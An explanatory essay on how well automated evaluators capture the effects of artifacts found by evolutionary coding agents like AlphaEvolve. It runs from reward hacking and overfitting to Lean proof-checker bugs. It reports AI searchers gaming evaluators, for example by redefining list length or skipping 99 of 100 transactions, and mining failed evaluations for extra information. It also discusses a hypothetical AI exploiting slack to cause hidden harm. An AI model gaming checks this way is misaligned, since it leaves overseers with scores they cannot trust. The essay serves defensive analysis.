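# How much of a search-found artifact's effect its evaluator measures, from proofs to action plans

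## Search, scoring and the effects a score leaves out

Evolutionary coding agents are AI systems that search for a good program by writing many candidates, scoring each one automatically and deriving the next candidates from the best. The user sometimes wants the program itself, but often wants only its output, such as an arrangement of spheres or a route through a warehouse. The best-known agent is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 and Google opened to all its cloud customers in July 2026. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files, while its predecessor, FunSearch, could change only a single function of 10 to 20 lines.

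The main evidence in favour of the winner of such a search is its score. The score measures only some of the winner's effects in use, and it misses much more of a delivery plan's effects than of a theorem's.

### One turn of the loop

A user gives AlphaEvolve a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program and an evaluation function (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*). The initial program can be crude, with one-line functions that return constants, as long as the whole thing runs, according to *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper that introduced the system (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). For the commercial version, Google Cloud asks for code that already works and only needs to perform better (*Overview of AlphaEvolve*). The user marks the blocks of code that the system may change, and the rest stays fixed. The evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve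 cannot modify, takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better.

Suppose the task is to find a graph, meaning a set of points with lines joining some of them, that has 50 points, no triangles, no loops of length four and as many lines as possible. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, use this example to explain the method. The evaluation function runs the candidate program, collects the graph it prints, looks for forbidden loops and counts the lines. One turn of the search then goes as follows:

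1. A sampler picks a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, adds a few others as inspiration, and assembles a prompt that contains them, their scores and the problem statement.
2. A language model replies with an edit: passages of code to find, and the text to put in their place. The 2025 version used a fast Gemini model for volume and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
3. The system applies the edit to the parent, which gives a child program.
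4. The evaluator runs the child and scores it. Users can arrange the tests in stages of rising difficulty, so that weak candidates drop out early. A full evaluation can take on the order of 100 hours of computing.
5. The child goes into the database with its scores. Better-scoring programs supply later parents, though the database also keeps a variety of programs so that the search does not settle on one idea too soon.

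The loop may run thousands of times. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that a search for the payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. In the commercial version, the evaluator runs on the customer's own machines and sends only scores back to Google, so the customer decides what counts toward the score.

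Even a count like Klarna's can understate the amount of searching. For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that themselves search for a good object within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and scored each program by the best object it found. One call to the language model could then start a search through millions of constructions using little compute.

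According to Bäuerle and colleagues, a run can produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Users mostly watch the curve of the best score and pictures of what the programs construct, rather than reading every program. A rise in score could reflect a new algorithm, a retuned old one, a recombination of ideas the language model already had, or a program fitted to the quirks of the evaluator, and the curve does not show which. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 tasks and labelled every edit by type. The most common type was adjusting numerical settings.

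*Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loop outside Google. Language models proposed circuits for quantum computers, and an independent evaluator verified and scored them. In seven of eight tasks, the winning circuits needed both fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates, a costly operation, than the best earlier circuits.

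### What goes into a score

A search returns an *artifact*, which may be a proof, a program, a rule, a design or a plan. The *evaluator* is the program or procedure that scores each candidate. Every evaluator contains a *scoring model*, the representation of the world it uses to score candidates. For the graph problem, the scoring model is the definition of the graph the user wants, and it is complete. For software it may be a test suite, and for a traffic rule it may be a simulator.

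The choice of scoring model can determine which artifacts a search can judge. Ordinary computers can run quantum programs only on small or restricted cases, so test runs would cover few of the cases such a program is meant to handle. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes a search that uses the rules of a logic instead. Agents write quantum programs in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, and use it to verify both a program's correctness and the resources it needs to run.

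An artifact's *scored effects* are the consequences of using it that change its score, and its *unscored effects* are those that don't. For example, AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. The evaluator rewarded methods that used fewer multiplications. It did not score the number of additions, the amount of data moved through memory or the buildup of rounding errors in a real program, although an engineer choosing a matrix routine would care about all three.

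A user can sometimes turn an unscored effect into a scored one. Novikov and colleagues give a program's simplicity as an example of a quality that is hard to write into an evaluation function. They have a language model grade it, then either add the grade to the scores or discard candidates that fail. But adding a language model's grade may also make the score easier to exploit. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable queries to cheap language models among the loopholes that their searches exploited.

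### Wrong scores and incomplete scores

A high score can mislead because the evaluator measured its target incorrectly. Even an accurate score can mislead if the artifact has other effects that nobody measured. People confuse these two failures, but they need different remedies.

The most obvious wrong scores come from an *evaluator exploit*, a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the task, usually called reward hacking in machine learning. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months and found it to be a frequent failure. One mathematician reported a candidate that defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. In Python, the language of these evaluators, the length of such an object is whatever number the object's own code returns. The search had no access to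 the evaluator's code but didn't need it, because the evaluator had to handle an object that the candidate had built.

Other exploits take advantage of approximate checks. A mathematical problem may require a function to be positive everywhere, while the evaluator tests it only at a finite set of points, so a candidate can pass even if it is negative between them. Georgiev and colleagues call such a check a leaky verifier. Novikov and colleagues addressed a related problem in the matrix search by rounding every entry of a candidate to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking it, which made the check exact.

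Scores can also be wrong without anything gaming the evaluator. Pelleriti and colleagues took winning solutions to programming-contest tasks from searches that had optimised against public tests, and rescored them on the contests' private tests. Two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that their gains on the public tests did not carry over. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. Keeping the best of many candidates on a fixed set of tests selects for luck and for fit to those particular tests, as well as for skill.

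Some of the gap between score and goal is deliberate. A mathematician in the AlphaEvolve study was looking for a small set of planes that together cut every edge of a shape, and the search stalled because the score gave no credit for near misses. They added partial credit for sets that cut most of the edges, but penalized each missed edge heavily because, as the mathematician pointed out, the 99% case is very different from the 100% case in this kind of problem. Users in the study also tracked separate cross-check numbers, such as the best score among candidates with no violations, so that the score guiding the search was not also the final measure of success.

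Such repairs do not make an incomplete score complete. The logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to reduce the distance its staff travel through a warehouse. The company's chief information officer, Rodolphe Bey, also credits the new routes with better working conditions and less wear on vehicles. But a score that counts only distance would have been just as high for equally short routes that sent everyone down the same aisle at once, and measuring the distance more carefully would not have revealed the crowding.

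A rough way to tell a wrong score from an incomplete one is to measure the same quantity again, independently and more carefully. If the number falls, the score was wrong. If it holds, any remaining concern is about an effect that wasn't scored. The answer depends on what the user took the score to mean. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* warns that search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, and gives the example of fast code with subtle errors that the tests miss. The score for that code was wrong if it was supposed to certify both correctness and speed, but accurate and incomplete if it was only supposed to measure speed. A better test suite fixes a wrong score, while an incomplete score requires someone to notice the missing effect and then measure or prevent it. Even a computer-checked proof, which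 removes nearly all doubt about whether a statement is true, doesn't establish what people will do with it.

### Five kinds of artifact

Search systems already produce artifacts of very different sorts:

- A mathematical result is a construction, formula or proof. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement in 11 dimensions of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record.
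- A code component does the same job as the software it replaces and does it better by some measure. AlphaEvolve made one version of FlashAttention, a routine at the core of many language models, 32% faster.
- An infrastructure heuristic is a rule that a shared system applies over and over to divide up its resources, like the one AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres.
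- A physical design is a description that somebody then builds or grows. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, mentions a circuit that went into the silicon of Google's next AI chips.
- An action plan is a series of steps for people or machines to carry out. FM Logistic's routing is the nearest real case. It beat a heavily optimised baseline by 10.4% and saves over 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Strictly, the search returned a routing program, and the plans are the routes that the program gives to the staff.

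### Why this bears on AI risk

The AlphaEvolve loop is evidence that some valuable work does not require a system to model the world at large and make plans in it. A long-standing worry about advanced AI is that a system able to do very valuable work would need to do both, and that such a planner might pursue its goals by harmful means or resist correction. In AlphaEvolve, the language model only has to suggest an edit to a piece of code. Ordinary software outside the model records past attempts and chooses among them, and a fixed program, which may deal only with graphs or running times, scores the results. No part of the loop has to represent electricity grids, company staff or the system's own future to find a better way to multiply matrices.

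The reach of this kind of search depends partly on how much useful work can be scored automatically. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), defines the system's scope as any problem whose solution can be described as an algorithm and automatically verified. This includes a lot of engineering and mathematics but excludes tasks that need experiments by hand, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge. InfoQ adds that it also excludes code whose quality is a matter of human judgment.

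The check is narrow, but the model that proposes the edits has broad knowledge, and the redefined list length is a small example of how that knowledge can be used against the check. The systems that propose candidates are also becoming more elaborate. In the quantum search that Kohli describes, teams of agents share results through wikis and discuss ideas at conferences, with formal proof as the check on their output. Keeping the search outside the model therefore limits the capabilities the system needs, but the model may still have others.

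Artifacts found by search also have effects outside it. AlphaEvolve was used to look for better ways to split up the large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training, and the evaluator timed each candidate on real chips. The winner made that operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so the search slightly sped up the development of the AI behind it. The evaluator measured speed accurately, but the score did not account for whether faster AI development is desirable.

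## How to decide whether an artifact is closed

Whether a score is enough depends on what someone plans to do with the artifact. A sorting program printed in a textbook has few effects, and the same program in the operating system of a billion phones has many. An artifact is *closed* in a stated use when every effect that matters is either scored or blocked, and *open* when some effect that matters is neither. Six steps lead to a verdict:

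1. State the use: who will run or read the artifact, where, and at what scale.
2. List the routes by which it can have effects: its behaviour when run, what people learn from it, how others adapt to it, copying or reuse, and physical action.
3. Mark each route as scored, blocked or neither.
4. Ask how the unscored effects vary with the score.
5. Ask how large and how reversible the worst of them are.
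6. Ask how much slack the evaluator leaves, and whether the searcher could use it on purpose.

In steps 1 to 3 the user finds the gaps, and in steps 4 to 6 the user decides whether each gap matters. An unscored, unblocked effect is acceptable if the search does not push it in a bad direction, its worst case is small or easy to undo, and the searcher could not use it deliberately. Otherwise the artifact is open in that use, and the user can narrow the use, block the route to the effect, or add the effect to the score and search again.

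### The use, the routes and the blocks

The statement of the use includes scale because an effect can be negligible for one copy and large for a thousand. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to build windmills. Many windmills in one area can change the wind enough to make the model wrong. Scale also makes rare faults frequent. If a billion phones each call a sorting program 100 times a day, a fault that occurs once in a billion calls will occur about 100 times a day.

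Suppose a search has found a faster sorting program, its evaluator measured correctness and speed, and a phone maker wants to put it in an operating system. Steps 2 and 3 might give the following list:

| Route | Possible effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour when run | Wrong order, slow running | Scored |
| Behaviour when run | Reading private files, using the network | Blocked, if the phone denies the program access |
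| What people learn | Readers of the code pick up a new technique | Neither |
| How others adapt | Other programs come to rely on how it orders equal items | Neither |
| Copying or reuse | Someone moves it to a device with much less memory | Neither |
| Physical action | Extra battery drain | Neither, unless speed tracks it closely |

Most of these gaps are harmless for a sorting program, but the list is still worth making because a user who considers only the program's output would miss four of the six rows.

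A route counts as scored only if the evaluator measures the effect under the conditions of the stated use. It counts as blocked only if something prevents the effect whatever the artifact contains. An instruction to the searcher does not block a route. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports that OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, did not enforce the user's marks around the code open to change when it applied edits. The paper used OpenEvolve to find rules for what a language model should drop from its working memory.

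Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, protect an evaluator in three ways. They instruct the searcher in its prompt not to read the evaluator's code, which works only if the searcher complies. To block access, they also keep the code in a separate service where possible and use software outside the searcher to reject any attempt to open it.

### How unscored effects vary with the score

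Let S be an artifact's score, R the value of everything the score leaves out, and S + R its total value, all in the same units. Shift S and R so that each averages zero over the candidates. A search that keeps the candidate with the highest S also keeps that candidate's R, whether it is high or low.

The size of this effect depends on how far the best of many candidates is above the average. James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced a related problem, the optimizer's curse, in 2006. In their example, which the forum article *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. This gap grows with the number of options. The expected maximum of n standard normal draws,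 written m(n) here, is about 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.85 for 10,000.

Smith and Winkler studied estimation errors, and their result applies directly to noisy scores. The standard correction is to shrink each score towards the average. If half the variance among scores is noise, the winner's true lead is about half its measured lead. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results but kept the finding that expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart.

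Shrinking the score does nothing about R. Suppose S and R are jointly normal with correlation r, and let σ be the standard deviation of R. A candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected R of r × σ × z. The best of n independent candidates is on average m(n) standard deviations above, so:

**expected R of the winner = r × σ × m(n)**

With 10,000 candidates, a correlation of −0.3 between S and R, and R spread four times as widely as S, the winner's score is 3.85 standard deviations of S above average. Its expected R, in the same units, is −0.3 × 4 × 3.85 = −4.62. The total is 3.85 − 4.62 = −0.77, so the user would do better on average by picking a candidate at random.

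Choosing from fewer candidates would have done less damage. The best of 100, for example, has an expected total of −0.50. But the sign of the expected total does not depend on n. It is negative whenever r is below −1 divided by the ratio of the spreads, which is −0.25 here. More selection pressure lowers the expected total when r is below that threshold and raises it when r is above.

If r is zero, the expected loss vanishes and the winner's expected total is the full 3.85. R still varies, so there is about a one in six chance that the winner is worse than the average candidate. The search has neither raised nor lowered R, so the winner's R is like that of a candidate picked at random. Someone can therefore learn about the winner's unscored effects by examining ordinary candidates.

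One way to estimate r is to measure R for a random sample of candidates, even if measuring it for all of them is impractical. With a sample of 100 and a true correlation of −0.3, the margin of error is about ±0.18, which is too wide to show whether r is above or below −0.25. The formula also treats candidates as independent draws, but an evolutionary search generates new candidates from the best old ones and can reach scores that no random sample would. For such a search, the winner's actual distance above random candidates, in standard deviations, is a better figure than m(n).

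You can often learn more from the mechanism than from a sample. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an optimizer that divides limited resources among several things a person values, but whose objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, everything the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the optimizer could improve its score by taking a little more from an omitted item.

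Their example is a content feed with four values: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four may sum to at most 100. An even split sets each at 5, for a total of 20. If the objective is the sum of only the first two and the others cannot fall below zero, the best-scoring feed has about 7.1 for each of the first two and zero for the rest. The score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total of all four falls from 20 to 14.1.

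A user at step 4 can therefore ask whether an unscored effect competes with the score for time, money, material or attention. If it does, r is probably negative. The theorem assumes that the optimizer raises the score as far as possible, which real searches seldom do, so it shows which way a search tends to push the unscored effect but is little help in predicting how far.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show why blocking works. If the optimizer must leave every omitted item unchanged, each gain in the score is an equal gain in total value. In the formula, this sets σ to zero, so the correlation no longer matters. They warn that it is hard to hold many unlisted things constant, which is a reason to do step 2 thoroughly.

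### When the extremes behave differently

A correlation measured on ordinary candidates may not hold for the winner. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize for it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways this happens. One, which they call extremal, occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship fails. They give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can handle. Readings taken in ordinary wind would not reveal the fault.

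Heavy tails are another reason to distrust the normal formula. A quantity has heavy tails when extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a score as the true goal plus an independent error. If goal and error are both normal, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates shrinks extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, that correlation can turn negative, and further selection does harm.

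An extreme score can come from an excellent candidate or from a huge error. When errors are heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed, nearly all the most extreme scores come from errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that, under conditions of this sort, as the required score rises without bound, the expected true value of the candidates that reach it falls back to the average of the whole pool.

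El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn their result into a rough limit on how selective a user should be when errors have heavy tails. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal, keeping less than about the top half can backfire. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, and keeping the best of 10,000 requires about 0.999999995. No practical evaluator of a messy real-world goal could show a correlation that high, so a user who suspects heavy tails should find and remove the source of the extreme errors rather than rely on a good correlation.

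### Evidence of overfitting, and the second evaluator

Evaluator exploits can give scores a heavy tail, because one flaw can lift a candidate that doesn't do the task far above all those that do. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on a set of standard tasks. In one task, a program had to schedule three workloads of 100 transactions each to finish quickly. The evaluator checked that the schedule put the transactions it contained in a valid order, but not that it contained all 100 from each workload. The best program from AdaEvolve, one of the systems, scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. It scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled every transaction scored 4,386.

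Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this exploit. Three runs, already more than usual in this field, would have had about a one in seven chance of finding it. More selection pressure made runs more likely to find the flaw, and once a run had found it, its score beat everything else.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, a follow-up by the same team (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), audited winning programs from five tasks. Three of the five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the work. On the scheduling task, AdaEvolve's apparent advantage over independent sampling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02 after the audit. In the worst run, the 69 top-scoring programs all used the same exploit, because high-scoring programs become the parents of later ones. The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks fully checked each output, and the audit found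 no degenerate winners there. Weak checks did not always lead to exploits. With a different language model, all 118 scheduling winners that the team examined placed every transaction.

Letting the searcher read the evaluator's code makes overfitting worse. When Ai and colleagues did this, the searcher's score in the search rose by 0.093 on average, but its score on instances unlike those in the search rose by only 0.009, about a tenth as much. On circle packing, where the evaluator measures the goal itself, reading the code changed results by less than 1%.

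Overfitting can also hide a safety problem. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich et al., 2026) evolved the software that turns a language model into a coding agent, and scored each variant on whether the agent's code worked and resisted attack. One variant scored perfectly on the search tasks because it had overfitted to them, so its score was no evidence that the agent's code would be secure on other tasks.

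However, *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026) found that evolved methods for judging how far to trust a model's output also worked on new data. It conjectures that the language model's prior knowledge, together with selection among whole programs, may steer the search towards solutions that generalize. This finding fits the mixed results that Pelleriti and colleagues had on private contest tests. Nobody can yet predict from the set-up alone whether an artifact will generalize, so a user has to test it on new data.

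The usual test is a *held-out evaluator*, a second evaluator that the search doesn't use. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), held-out evaluation starts only after the search has fixed its final candidate, and it returns nothing to the searcher. Yu and colleagues likewise choose their winner on the search tasks alone. But an evaluator called "held-out" can still be part of the search. In the search for working-memory rules mentioned earlier, the held-out stage determines which programs enter the archive and which they replace, so the winner can be overfitted to that stage too.

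*Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026) suggests a compromise in which a validation tool only detects overfitting, so that the search stops refining the affected programs. This would give the search much less information than a full score does. But the tool would still filter candidates, and over dozens of generations some would pass by luck, so a user would want one more evaluator that the search had never used. The paper reports such a test for one of its winning programs, a radio receiver. The search had used one model of how radio signals spread, and the receiver also matched a neural-network receiver on two other models.

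A second evaluator also needs to be free of the flaw it is meant to expose. New test cases expose a program that has memorized the old ones, but they don't help when both evaluators rely on the same false information. In another of the audited tasks, the evaluator calculated the cost of a plan for sending data between data centres from figures that the program itself supplied. Running the program again gave the same false cost, and only a comparison with the real network revealed the error.

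Reviewers that read the code can catch some of this. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) have an independent AI agent inspect each candidate that passes evaluation, and keep suspected exploits from becoming parents. Bäuerle and colleagues describe a critique agent for AlphaEvolve that looks for known loopholes before the search begins. It caught many, but reward hacks were still common during the searches.

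A held-out evaluator that measures R rather than S can help choose an artifact as well as detect problems. In the example with r = −0.3, the winner's expected total was −0.77. If the user instead shortlists the 100 highest scorers out of 10,000, measures R accurately for each, and picks the one with the best R, the expected total in the normal model is about +9. A measurement that is impractical to run 10,000 times may be feasible 100 times, and in this example it is far more useful than further searching.

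### The worst unscored effect

An expected value is a poor guide when the possible loss is irreversible. In the example with r = 0, the winner is expected to be 3.85 better than average, but it has about a one in forty chance of being at least 4 worse than average. With r = −0.3, that chance is about one in five. A user might accept either chance if a value of −4 means a slow web page, but neither is acceptable if it means a death.

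The size of the worst case depends on how low an omitted value can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly general conditions on preferences and resources, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off, provided at least one omitted value can fall low enough. If an omitted value can't fall far, even a search that drives it to its minimum may do little damage. If a sorting program in a spreadsheet uses too much memory, the spreadsheet crashes and the user restarts it. The same fault in the controller of a hospital drug pump could do far more harm.

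Reversibility depends on whether someone would notice the harm, whether they could withdraw the artifact, and whether withdrawal would repair the harm. A company can remove a faulty program from its own server within minutes, but once it has published the code, it can't recall copies held by people it doesn't know about or undo what readers have learned from it. Reversibility can therefore differ between routes for the same artifact.

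Speed also matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that having a person revise the objective at regular intervals can guarantee improvement if the optimizer wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Without the assumption about waste, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch the optimizer off at once. A planned rollback therefore offers protection only if someone is watching the unscored effect and can act before the damage spreads.

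### Slack and questions with one right answer

The unscored effects discussed so far have been by-products of a search for high scores. *Slack* is the searcher's freedom to choose when many different artifacts would pass the same check, and the searcher might make that choice for reasons of its own.

The forum post *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* illustrates this with a user who asks a powerful AI for a program that sorts a list and a proof that it does so. The AI returns a program that sorts the list correctly and also starts a nuclear war. The proof is valid because the statement it proves is only about the order of the list, so the check accepts all of the many programs that sort lists, whatever else they do.

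Step 4 shows what deliberate choice adds. With r = 0 and no intent, the winner's expected R is zero. If 100 candidates share the top score and the searcher picks the one with the lowest R, the expected R is −4 × 2.51, or about −10, using the earlier spread of 4. The correlation over the whole pool is still zero. A reassuring sample of ordinary candidates therefore proves little if the searcher can tell candidates apart in ways that the evaluator cannot.

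The post proposes removing the choice by asking only questions that have one right answer that people can check. Its simplest model is an AI that tries to prove or disprove a given statement. Software checks the proof and then hides it, so the outside world learns only "true", "false" or "gave up". If the logic is consistent, no statement has both a valid proof and a valid disproof, so the AI can only hand over a proof it has found or pretend to give up. The user shuts it down if it gives up more than 1% of the time.

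The remaining slack is small. In 100 questions that the AI could answer, it may give up on at most one, which allows 101 possible patterns, or under seven bits of slack. A program with 100 places where either of two equivalent expressions would work has 100 bits of slack from those choices alone.

This restriction makes a very capable system less useful, as the post acknowledges, because each run yields at most one bit. Some richer questions also have unique answers. For example, a whole number has only one set of prime factors, and anyone can check them by multiplication. But most practical requests, including "write a program that meets this specification", allow many answers. The post describes an unsuccessful search for a problem with unique answers to which every easily checked problem could be reduced.

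The post's fallback is to disguise the question from the AI. The user turns a problem into one about matching two graphs, shuffles the labels at random, and unshuffles the answer afterwards. The AI can still choose among answers but should not be able to tell what its choice will do. However, the post defines the matching problem as graph isomorphism, which complexity theorists do not believe is general enough for this purpose. Finding one graph inside another is general enough, and the same shuffling would work for it.

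A commenter objects that an AI with enough knowledge of the world could recognize the problem through the disguise. The post itself gives an example, in which the AI spots the text of Wikipedia inside the graphs. Another commenter points out that an AI might find a flaw in the proof checker, and asks why anyone would run a system that was looking for ways to do harm. These objections matter most for a very capable searcher with goals of its own. For today's systems, reducing slack is an easy precaution. For example, a trusted tool can rewrite a program in a standard form, which removes choices of naming and layout but not of method.

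A unique answer can still do harm. The prime factors of a large number may let someone decrypt another person's messages, even though the AI had no choice about which factors to return. Uniqueness removes the searcher's influence over R, but the answer's consequences still have to go through steps 2 to 5.

Whether current searchers use slack on purpose depends on whether seeking a better score counts as a purpose. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports an audit of 90 runs of evolutionary search. Most failed evaluations had exposed the location of the evaluator's files, but no program used it or reached the hidden test instances. In two runs, the searcher deliberately used failed evaluations to get extra information that could improve its score. The audit found nothing like the sorting program, where the searcher uses its freedom to bring about something unrelated to the task.

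Evidence from weaker systems is of limited use at step 6. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a model optimizes harder against an imperfect score. They cautioned that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the score strategically, and that the patterns they found might not hold for models that were. A user should therefore judge the searcher by what it can do now, asking whether it knows enough about the intended use to foresee an artifact's unscored effects and whether the check leaves it room to choose among them.

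## Checking that a mathematical result is correct

If a proof checker accepts a proof of a formally stated theorem, the theorem is almost certainly true, no matter how a search found the proof. But the checker may have a flaw, or the theorem may not be the one people were asking about. Many search-found results have no formal proof, and the evidence for them is a numerical test or an argument in ordinary mathematical prose.

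### How a proof checker works

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and mathematicians have adopted it more widely than any other proof checker. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", meaning that no researcher can personally verify every result their work relies on.

Proving a theorem in Lean starts with writing its statement in Lean's formal language. The proof usually follows as a script of short commands, such as "simplify" or "argue by induction". Lean expands the script into a formal proof with every step spelled out. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each step against a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one.

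The statement 2 + 2 = 4 is a simple example. Lean defines 2 as the number after the number after 0. It defines addition by two rules: a + 0 is a, and a plus the number after b is the number after a + b. The kernel applies the second rule twice and the first rule once, which reduces both sides to the fourth number after 0. A deep theorem needs many more steps and more kinds of rule, but the kernel checks it in the same way.

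The kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how. If a bug in a command or a language model's guess produces a wrong step, the kernel rejects it. Checking is also fast enough that a proof's length matters little. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one recent kernel checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

The user still has to trust the kernel, the software around it, the axioms the proof assumes, and the match between the formal statement and the question people meant to ask.

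How carefully a Lean proof needs to be checked depends on who wrote it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and such a program can add a theorem without sending it to the kernel for checking, or even damage the user's system. The blue tick marks that Lean's editor shows beside an accepted theorem are usually enough for an honest author's work, but not for the output of a search.

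### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to write a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, which he published on July 25, 2026. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. According to Brossard's (2026) security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Lean's report on the proof listed no axioms.

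Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that is always false. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False can accept a proof of any statement. The disproof had exposed a bug in Lean and was not evidence against the Collatz conjecture. De Moura and colleagues had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report, and a repaired version came out the same day.

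De Moura's August 1 postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the episode to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part, but the week-old version had a different bug, which its developers had since fixed. The disproof exploited both. Both bugs were in the programs that applied the rules of Lean's logic, and the rules themselves were sound.

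A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* explains that lean4lean's code derives directly from the official kernel and so probably shares some of that kernel's bugs.

Brossard concluded that rechecking with an independent kernel had not been enough. De Moura argued that the method still works for users who keep both kernels up to date, because getting an invalid proof past two independent kernels took two separate bugs. The facts support de Moura, but only narrowly. A current copy of nanoda on July 25 no longer had the bug that the disproof needed, but that bug had been fixed only a week earlier.

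The timing is still unexplained. Kumar thought it was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that models strong enough to find the official kernel's bug had only just become available. If the model did use the report, an old copy of a checker becomes riskier to rely on once someone publishes its flaws.

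### What the other kernels caught and missed

The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. A week earlier, Lean's developers had fixed a kernel flaw that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the flaw only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel.

Lean's comparator tool guards against this kind of attack. It builds an untrusted proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and exports the finished proof as data. It then checks the data outside the sandbox, where the author's code can't interfere. Comparator gives no protection if the kernel accepts a false proof from the data alone, as it did in the Collatz case. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists two such bugs, including the Collatz one, and notes that comparator's users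 needed an outside kernel such as nanoda to be safe from them.

More fixes followed on August 21. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used the company's internal models to find a flaw in how the kernel cached earlier comparisons, and an OpenAI agent then used it to construct two false proofs. Nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof based on another flaw fixed that day. Lean's developers believe lean4lean does not have that other flaw. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) also describes faults outside the kernel's code, in Lean's handling of memory and in GMP, the library it uses for very large numbers.

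| Flaw | Exposed to it | Protected from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hulin's bug (July 22) | Official kernel with hostile code in its process | Comparator |
| Collatz bug (July 28) | Official kernel, lean4lean; also week-old nanoda, through its own bug | Current nanoda |
| Remembered comparisons (August 21) | Official kernel | Nanoda |
| Faulty test of what counts as a proposition (August 21) | Official kernel, nanoda | Lean4lean, its developers believe |
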